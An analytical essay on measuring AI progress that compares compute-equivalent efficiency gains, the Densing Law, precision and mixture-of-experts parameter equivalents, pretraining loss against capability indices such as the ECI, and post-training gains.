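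With 2019 as a fixed reference, the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP are 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for model recipes, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold per year. Byrnes points out that better training data improves perplexity on a fixed text only slightly, so Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate probably leaves out most of the gain from data.

Even so, total progress in Patel and Han's experiment is well below threefold a year. The two yearly gains multiply to 1.88, and the rate they found for both changes together is only 1.57. Their models are tiny, and they studied only pretraining. If important gains grow with scale or come from later training, an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP should yield a lower rate. The result is therefore compatible with the higher estimates, but it shows that public improvements in pretraining do not produce sixfold gains at every scale.

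Patel and Han also warn against reading the factor of 3.7 as the value of model research. Much of that research made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into the available memory. A comparison at a fixed small budget cannot measure this benefit, because the 2019 recipe works well enough at that budget.

### Updating the reference every few months

How much these choices matter depends on what the yearly rate is for. Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that had taken over AI research could keep speeding up their own progress without more hardware. In many models of this scenario, the answer depends on the ratio

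r = growth rate of training efficiency / growth rate of research input

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Compute would stay roughly constant in such a scenario, so r should exclude gains that come from applying an invention at ever larger scale.

Davidson shows the size of the error with the invented company, whose 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, a gain of 3.3. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.33 comes from tripling the compute.

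Growth rates are logarithms of these gains, so the correction multiplies r by ln 2.5 / ln 3.33, or 0.76. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which is enough to cross the threshold.

Updating the reference more often shrinks this error. Suppose the company replaces its reference every quarter, and both its compute and the slope of its scaling curve increase steadily through the year. Each comparison then covers a quarter of the growth in log compute and about a quarter of the change in slope, so its error, in logarithms, is a sixteenth of the error from a single yearly comparison. The four quarterly errors add up to a quarter of the yearly error. This inflates the year's progress by a factor of about 1.07 instead of 1.33, and r falls by only about 7%.

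Even a sudden change of slope causes little distortion when the reference is updated quarterly. If compute triples over the year, and the slopes are those Gundlach and colleagues measured, a switch from the LSTM to the Transformer would inflate that quarter's comparison by about 11%. Later comparisons would not be inflated, because the Transformer would then be the reference.

Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and concludes that the bias in their figures is small. The bias is much larger with a fixed old reference. Forethought reports, based on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did historically, but only a 155-fold gain if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, so the correction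 would roughly halve r.

Davidson's conclusion rests on a guess about company practice and on made-up gains, and outsiders cannot check either. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for scale dependence in public models but had too few frontier models at different amounts of compute to test for it. A company could settle the matter for its own methods by publishing, at each update, the scaling curve of the old methods and the scores of the new methods at both the old and new compute budgets. Davidson calls on companies to release such data, as do the speakers in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

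These figures would still not measure how compute helps researchers find improvements. As Forethought points out, an invention that helps more at large scale is also easier to notice in large experiments. Researchers may have found last quarter's improvement only because their test runs had grown, but a comparison at the old compute budget would count all of it as better methods.

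## Converting models into parameter counts

Training compute matters most to the company that pays for it, while people who only run the finished model care more about its parameter count, which largely determines how much memory and computation each answer takes. Parameter counts are also public for models with downloadable weights, even when the developer doesn't disclose the training compute.

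Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, convert models into parameter counts. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Dividing this by the model's actual size gives its capability density. If a model with 8 billion parameters matches the score of a reference model with 24 billion, its density is 3.

### How the Densing Law works

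Xiao and colleagues first trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the text behind their own small model MiniCPM-3-4B. They gave each size between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter. They then measured the loss on the answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written out, and fitted

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

Models this small score little better than chance on benchmarks, so the second stage used stronger ones, with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. An S-shaped curve fitted to these models converts the loss into a benchmark score.

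To convert a target, one reads both curves backwards. The target's score gives a loss L̂, and the loss gives the effective size:

N̂ = [a / (L̂ − b/D₀^β)]^(1/α)

D₀ is the amount of data the reference is assumed to see, which Xiao and colleagues set at one trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open base models, using MMLU, HumanEval, BBH (hard reasoning problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 the following year. A line fitted to the logarithms of the record densities gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, which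 is nearly elevenfold growth a year.

The conversion extrapolates far beyond the reference models. Gemma-2-9B, at a density of 3, is equivalent to about 27 billion parameters, over thirty times the size of the largest reference model, which was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion in the formula. Xiao and colleagues checked the second stage, from loss to score, on two larger models, and it predicted their scores well. This supports that stage but not the extrapolation from size to loss, which also leaves out the irreducible loss.

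"Densing Law of LLMs" gives mostly practical reasons for using density. It argues that companies now spend more on running models than on training them, and that phones need small models. Density also puts models of very different sizes on one scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was among the best open models of its time but did not have the highest density. As evidence, the paper cites a fall in the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. But better software for running models also lowered prices, so the fall is only loose evidence about density.

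### How much data the reference sees

Loss depends on both parameters and data, so converting a model into an equivalent parameter count requires choosing a reference amount of data, D₀. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose a target model has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and follows this law exactly, so it is no improvement on the reference recipe. Its parameter term, 482/N^0.348, is 0.172 and its data term, 2,085/D^0.366, is 0.031. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.82 gives a loss of 2.024. A reference model trained on one trillion tokens has a data term of 0.085, so it needs a parameter term of 0.119 to match that loss. Solving 482/N^0.348 = 0.119 gives about 23 billion parameters, so the target's density is 23/8, or about 2.9.

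The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of reference data and for a target of the same size trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, as the first Llama was.

| Tokens the reference sees | Density, target trained on 1.4 trillion | Density, target trained on 15 trillion | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 trillion | 3.1 | 12 | 3.8 times |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 times |
| 15 trillion | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.9 times |

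The choice of D₀, the number of tokens the reference model is trained on, affects the doubling time as well as the densities because it does not cancel out of the rise in density. If the reference model is trained on fewer than about 90 billion tokens, it cannot match the better target with any number of parameters.

A fixed D₀ also favours large models. With one trillion reference tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model built by the same recipe and trained on 15 trillion tokens has a density of 21, compared with 2.9 for the smaller model. A 405-billion-parameter model has no equivalent, because its loss is lower than any reference model could reach on a trillion tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis behind the measure, which Tsinghua University describes as saying that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density whatever their size. These figures depend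 on the Chinchilla constants. Xiao and colleagues' own constants give Llama-3.1-405B a finite density, but in their formula too, N̂ grows without limit as L̂ approaches b/D₀^β.

One could instead give the reference the same number of tokens as the target. Every model in this example would then have a density of 1, and density would measure only the quality of the recipe. But someone who only runs the model benefits from the extra training, and a fixed D₀ includes that benefit in the density.

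### What raises density

Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better training data. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the law could simply result from developers spending ever more compute on small models. The example suggests that this is part of the explanation. Llama 3 came out 14 months after the first Llama, long enough for a sixteenfold rise in density at the published rate. The increase from 1.4 to 15 trillion training tokens accounts for a factor of 2.4, or about a third of that rise on a logarithmic scale. It also multiplies the training compute of a model of fixed size by almost eleven.

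Benjamin and Lawrence also object to the tiny in-house reference models, missing controls and what they call statistical tricks. They don't explain the last two objections, but the first is easy to confirm from the paper.

Distillation can raise density too, because the formula excludes the teacher model's size and the compute used on it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 billion parameters on a much larger model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. It might match a 40-billion-parameter reference on MATH, for a density of 10, but score no higher on a history test than other models of its size, for a density of 1. But distillation does not reliably raise density. Xiao and colleagues compared five pruned or distilled models with the larger originals, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser. They suspect that the developers had not trained the others for long enough.

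Training aimed at the benchmarks has a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues left out assistant versions of models because the data used to make them may resemble the test questions, but they note that many developers now mix such data into pretraining, and they did not correct for this. The law follows only the record densities, so inflated scores are more likely to be included, just as underestimates were in Scher's compute records.

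There is good evidence, however, that density has not risen on everything. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about mostly obscure facts, such as the year a particular museum opened, and tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed number of parameters, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 points, so at this rate density would double about every three years. Even at the top of the confidence interval, it would double about every 14 months.

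Scores at a fixed size rose much faster on some other tests. They rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.6 on MMLU. They rose by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, though that figure is based on just ten models. Li's explanation is that better training can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, whereas a model has to store each arbitrary fact separately. We can't tell from these slopes how much of the gain on reasoning tests comes from general skill and how much from training for the tests.

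Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in several ways and never found a meaningful trend, but they reject the word "falsifies" because the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts. Their objection seems right, but the result does rule out treating density as a property of a model apart from the test.

### One model, three parameter equivalents

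Li also used the relation in reverse to estimate the parameter counts of models whose developers do not publish them. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that, contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero in each group of questions, which helped small models most. They removed this adjustment and 131 ambiguous or wrong questions, and got about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

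The estimates are so sensitive because the line is shallow, so one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the equivalent parameter count by about 16%. Refusals also count as not knowing the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often. Benjamin and Lawrence don't claim confidence in their own estimate of 1.5 trillion, and they take the spread as a sign that the method is unreliable.

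### Models at lower precision

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Fewer bits save memory but round each number more coarsely, which is called quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat a model trained with P bits as a smaller model trained at high precision:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures sensitivity to rounding. The cube is there because rounding affects the parameters, the values passed between layers and the stored attention values, each by roughly the same factor. The reference is a dense model of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens at 16 bits or more.

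With an illustrative γ of 4, a model with 8 billion parameters counts as 7.6 billion at 16 bits, 5.2 billion at 8 bits and 2.0 billion at 4 bits. Because the count is below 8 billion even at 16 bits, the formula's reference is, strictly speaking, a model with unlimited precision.

Many users instead round a model after training, and then no fixed multiplier works. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, rounding added more loss the more data the model had been trained on, and eventually further pretraining made the rounded model worse. Suppose rounding adds 0.02 to the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla law, the rounded model is then equivalent to an unrounded one with 5.8 billion parameters trained on the same data.

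Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to 465 small models with integer rounding and concluded that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of training compute. Later work shows that their findings depend heavily on the method. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate multiplier for each precision and, with a better training method, finds the best trade-off at around 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the earlier formula deviates significantly from measured results in floating-point formats, whose rounding error is roughly proportional to the number being rounded.

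*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical study of a simpler problem, finds that rounding errors of constant size, as in integer formats, reduce both the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Proportional errors, as in floating-point formats, reduce only the effective data. If this result carries over from linear regression, a parameter equivalent would be the wrong unit for floating-point models. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count, calculated with a formula that gives the full count at high precision.

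### Mixture-of-experts models

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) defines the effective parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model as the size of a dense model with the same loss. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts per layer, each on 130 billion tokens. The dense reference is therefore also a model trained on 130 billion tokens.

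With Clark and colleagues' constants for the best of three methods, a model that uses 100 million parameters per token and has 64 experts is equivalent to a dense model of about 460 million. The gain falls from 4.6-fold to about threefold at one billion parameters per token and disappears at 937 billion. Tian and colleagues found instead that the gain grows with compute. The fixed amount of data in Clark and colleagues' study probably explains part of the conflict, since a huge model trained on only 130 billion tokens gains little from more parameters. Clark and colleagues stress that their numbers hold only at that token count, and they expect the gain to persist at larger model sizes with more data.

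Later scaling laws include the amount of training data as a variable. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fit a single law to dense and mixture-of-experts models, using the parameters active per token, the number of tokens and the number of experts. Based on more than 280 experiments, they conclude that a mixture-of-experts model can need less memory than a dense model of equal quality. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds total size, the number of active experts and the share of experts that process every token. In the theory of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), loss falls with active parameters at the same rate as in dense models, and extra experts mainly change the constants. The gain over a dense reference would then be roughly the same at every size.

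Calculating a density also requires choosing which actual parameter count to divide by. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, about 33 times as many as it uses for each token, so its density is about 33 times higher if only the active parameters are counted. Active parameters are the natural choice when comparing computation per token, and total parameters when comparing memory.

Whether total or active parameters better reflect a model's ability depends on the task. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that more experts help a lot with memorization, while the gains on complex reasoning tend to level off. On Li's factual questions, total parameters explain 67% of the variance between mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters explain 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this overstates the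 difference, because most of the models have similar active sizes, between about 10 and 40 billion. In the first version of the data, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence still agree that, on these questions, a model with 600 billion total parameters performs like a dense model of that size, even if it uses only 37 billion per token.

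## How the choice of test changes the conversion

A different test can change which of two models has the larger equivalent, because it changes the models' scores. A different reference can change the gap between their equivalents but not their order, as long as the reference scores higher with more compute. Under that condition, the model with the higher score always gets the larger equivalent.

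Analysts mostly use pretraining loss, a single benchmark score, or an index that combines many benchmarks. Loss measures only the base model, whereas benchmarks usually measure the finished model.

### Models with lower loss and a lower index

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indices give each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks.

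The losses and AECI scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article. The last column gives Epoch AI's public ECI scores with 90% intervals.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
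| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three Claude losses are nearly equal, but they are not close to OpenAI's.

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet o1 and o3 both score higher on the index. The public scores confirm the reversal, and the intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 are almost six points apart. The check is only partial because the AECI takes much of its data on other companies' models from Epoch AI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

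o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They can do this on a benchmark, but a loss test requires them to predict the next token immediately. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Measured by loss, o3 is equivalent to less compute than GPT-4.5 in every reference family whose loss falls with compute, but measured by the index, it is equivalent to more. The largest Llama 2 model used ten times as much compute as the smallest and scores 15.2 points higher on the public ECI. At that rate, o3's 9.4-point lead over GPT-4.5 makes its compute equivalent about four times as large.

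The gap between the two tests grows over longer periods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's graph, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. On the public ECI, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. The loss comparison is more useful for judging how good OpenAI's pretraining was in those years, and the ECI comparison for judging what its products could do.

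### What a loss figure depends on

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a model's errors on a file of 1,000 bytes add up to 250. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, makes 250 pieces of the file, the loss is 1.00. If it makes 200 longer pieces, the loss is 1.25, even though the model predicts the file as a whole equally well. Counting the error per byte removes the difference:

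bits per byte = loss × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

Both tokenizers give 0.36 bits per byte.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced one with about 200,000. If the newer tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 2% fewer tokens, an unchanged model's loss per token would rise by about 0.018, nearly two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected switch would hide some progress after GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4.5 and o3 change places, since both came after the switch.

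Loss also depends on which text the developer held out. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's figures measure next-token prediction on held-out code. Each company used its own code, and mostly routine code is easier to predict than code containing more decisions that a model has to work out.

Suppose two companies have equally good models. In the first company's held-out code, 80% of the tokens are routine, with a loss of 0.1, and 20% are hard, with a loss of 4.0, so the average loss is 0.88. In the second company's code, 30% of the tokens are hard, so with the same losses the average is 1.27. If both companies reduce the loss on hard tokens by a tenth, the first company's average falls by 0.08 and the second's by 0.12.

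oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the losses themselves. The example shows that even this goes too far, because the second company's slope is half as large again for the same progress. Longer tokens would inflate the slope as well. A safer comparison is how much each company's own slope has changed, because a constant factor cancels out of that ratio.

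A developer could also change the loss deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing one is infinite. A milder version would be harder to notice. If a model gave one token in every 500 a probability of one in a billion, those tokens would add about 0.04 to its average loss, more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

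Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch crude tricks. They worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all companies. If losses were measured in bits per byte, this test set would account for differences in text and tokenizer, but not for differences in what the models were trained to predict.

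Even then, converting loss into compute requires a reference curve, including its irreducible loss. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties, according to Larsen and colleagues. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower than that. A fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI reports that a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics, is worth

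[(0.904 − E)/(0.76 − E)]^6.5

times the compute, if one borrows the Chinchilla exponent. With a floor E of 0.3 this is a factor of 6, and with a floor of 0.6 it is a factor of 65.

### The break in OpenAI's loss in 2026

The published losses bend sharply. Cotra and Denain of METR, which tests AI models, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 and found the sevenfold acceleration, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

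The factor of seven depends on the fit. Other reasonable fits give between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. One reason may be that the loss was far from falling in a straight line in the earlier period. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop roughly as large as that of the fitted line from 2022 to February 2026.

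The bend may have appeared because pretraining research sped up, or because a backlog cleared. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that research and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

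If gw is right, the steep line is a poor guide to the future, and a long-term average is a better one. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at about 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, which is about twice the rate of the first line and less than a third of that of the second.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the measurement itself produced the bend. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Anthropic's curve provides a partial check because it comes from different code. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that the two curves differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. A similar but weaker bend at a second company makes it less likely that measurement error alone explains the result. A backlog would also produce OpenAI's flat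 stretch, so the evidence favours a mixture of a real speed-up and delayed progress.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), bends when OpenAI's loss does. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the MCI. The public scores of OpenAI's models are consistent with this. They rose by 10.6 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, and by 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 13 points a year. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest acceleration, but not a sevenfold one.

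In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a possible reason. A benchmark score depends on both how well the base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for example to reason, check its work and try again. The balance between these two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Models can use output tokens freely in both indices, so getting better at using them can raise the index while loss hardly changes.

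This explains the years before 2026 well, when loss was flat and the index rose, but explaining 2026 requires a further coincidence. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year, with 1 point from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens. If the contribution from loss grows to 7 points and the total stays at 14, the contribution from token use has to fall to 7 in the same year. That could happen if developers had already made the easiest improvements to reasoning. If the explanation is right, a bend should appear when the same models are tested without reasoning tokens. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

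The index also has a bend, but at a different time. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a 2026 comment on the discussion site LessWrong, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An analyst would therefore date OpenAI's acceleration to 2024 using the index but to 2026 using loss.

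### How a combined index is built

A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. Both o1 and o3 would get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, while GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An index combines tests of different difficulty into one scale.

The ECI uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Each model m has a capability S, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

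score(m, b) = σ(α_b(S_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score 73%.

A fitting program chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The missing scores are acceptable because the method links models indirectly. If models A and B share no benchmark but each shares some with model C, the fit can still place A and B on one scale. Psychologists use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare people who sat different exams.

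The scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving every slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so its points are defined only relative to those two models.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software for the AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect Epoch AI's data with Anthropic's, so a handful of shared benchmarks determines how far apart Claude and its competitors appear. AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic introduced the index with its model Claude Mythos Preview and published it only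 as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read the values from the plot.

One way to judge an index is to test whether it predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability index to predict METR's time horizons, and it explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons on models held out from the fit. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and predictions from SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, were worse than guessing the average. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but those results cover few models.

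The index still describes each model with one number, so its predictions miss differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognition of places in images. Gemini models did the reverse. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, where the index predicts 50%. Its capability on that benchmark is 0.41 higher than the index value. With Ho, Denain and colleagues' average Llama slope of 0.168 per unit of ln C, this difference multiplies the model's compute equivalent by e^(0.41/0.168), or about 11.

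### Adding, dropping and saturating benchmarks

The index tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, all the results lie on the flat end of the S-curve, where they provide little information about its midpoint. Ho, Denain and colleagues suspect that this inflates their difficulty estimates for the hardest tests. The first models to do well on such a test may then be rated too highly. If a model's capability were estimated from that test alone, overestimating the test's difficulty by 0.3 would raise the capability estimate by 0.3 and multiply the model's compute equivalent by six.

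When a benchmark saturates, a conversion based on it alone becomes unreliable. With a slope of 2, a fall in score from 99% to 98% divides the compute equivalent by eight. A saturated benchmark does little direct harm in the joint fit because it hardly affects the estimates for strong models, which then depend on the few tests that are still difficult. But dropping saturated tests often removes the only link between new models and old ones.

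Guessing and faulty questions also distort the ends of the scale, because the basic formula uses a range from 0% to 100%. For one benchmark, Epoch AI corrects for guessing as Krajewski and colleagues do, and it counts the highest attainable score as 100%. If guessing gives 25% and the highest attainable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

A model's index can thus change while the model stays the same. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 on the version of the public ECI used in Epoch AI's analysis of the recent speed-up, and scores 153.06 on a later version. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's AECI from 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that all the other values on the plot had moved slightly, and had to recalculate the relation between the AECI and time horizons.

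Small shifts in the scores can add up to a large change in the conversion. Ho, Denain and colleagues' slope for Llama 2, converted to ECI points using the two fixed models, is about 11 points for a tenfold rise in compute. In the later public data, the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, which differ about tenfold in compute, are 15.2 points apart. A gain of 20 points is therefore equivalent to 67 times as much compute with the first slope and 21 times as much with the second. The Llama 2 scores have intervals more than ten points wide, so noise could account for the difference. Even so, an analyst who takes the scores from one version and the slope from another would get the wrong equivalent.

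### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Each equal step on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If a step takes a model from 50% to 73%, the next step of the same size takes it to 88%. The ECI frontier has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that models have gained the same amount of ability each year.

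Nothing in the benchmark data requires this scale. Define a new capability S′ = e^S and a new difficulty D′ = e^D. The formula for the expected score becomes

score = S′^α / (S′^α + D′^α)

and every prediction is exactly the same as before. The distances between models are different, however. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' table, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the two steps are similar, at 0.49 and 0.56. On the new scale the steps are 3.1 and 6.1, and the second is almost twice as large. Progress that was linear in S is exponential in S′, and no benchmark result can show which description is right.

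Compute equivalents partly avoid this problem. If the target's score lies between those of two reference models, stretching the scale keeps it there, so the equivalent lies somewhere between the two models' compute whichever scale the analyst uses. Beyond the largest reference model, the analyst has to extrapolate a curve, and a relation that is straight in S is bent in S′. Converting a frontier model into Llama units therefore depends entirely on the assumption that S rises in a straight line with log compute.

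### Gains from post-training

The choice of test matters most for post-training, meaning everything a developer does to improve a model after pretraining. The step from GPT-4o to o3 has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 when measured by loss, since the two models' losses differ by only 0.002. But post-training methods can produce larger gains than most advances in pretraining when measured by benchmarks.

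*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts published benchmark results for many such methods into compute-equivalent gains. The methods fall into five groups: using tools such as a web browser, better prompts, programs that call a model repeatedly, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most gains were more than fivefold and some more than twentyfold, although fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

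Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe what the methods added to the models of the time. Developers have since trained models to use many of the same techniques without being prompted. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped a lot when a model would otherwise answer at once, but it adds little to a model that always reasons first. The gains also can't be multiplied together, because each was measured on a benchmark that the method's inventors chose to demonstrate it.

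*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimated a gain of about tenfold on some benchmarks. As a rough check, the next table takes the difference in public ECI scores between the models in each of four pairs and converts it with two reference slopes. The slope from Llama 2 is 15.2 points per tenfold rise in compute. The slope from the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models is 8.0 points.

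| Pair | Rise in ECI | Gain in Llama 2 compute | Gain in Llama 3.1 compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 8 | 54 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.3 | 16 | 190 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
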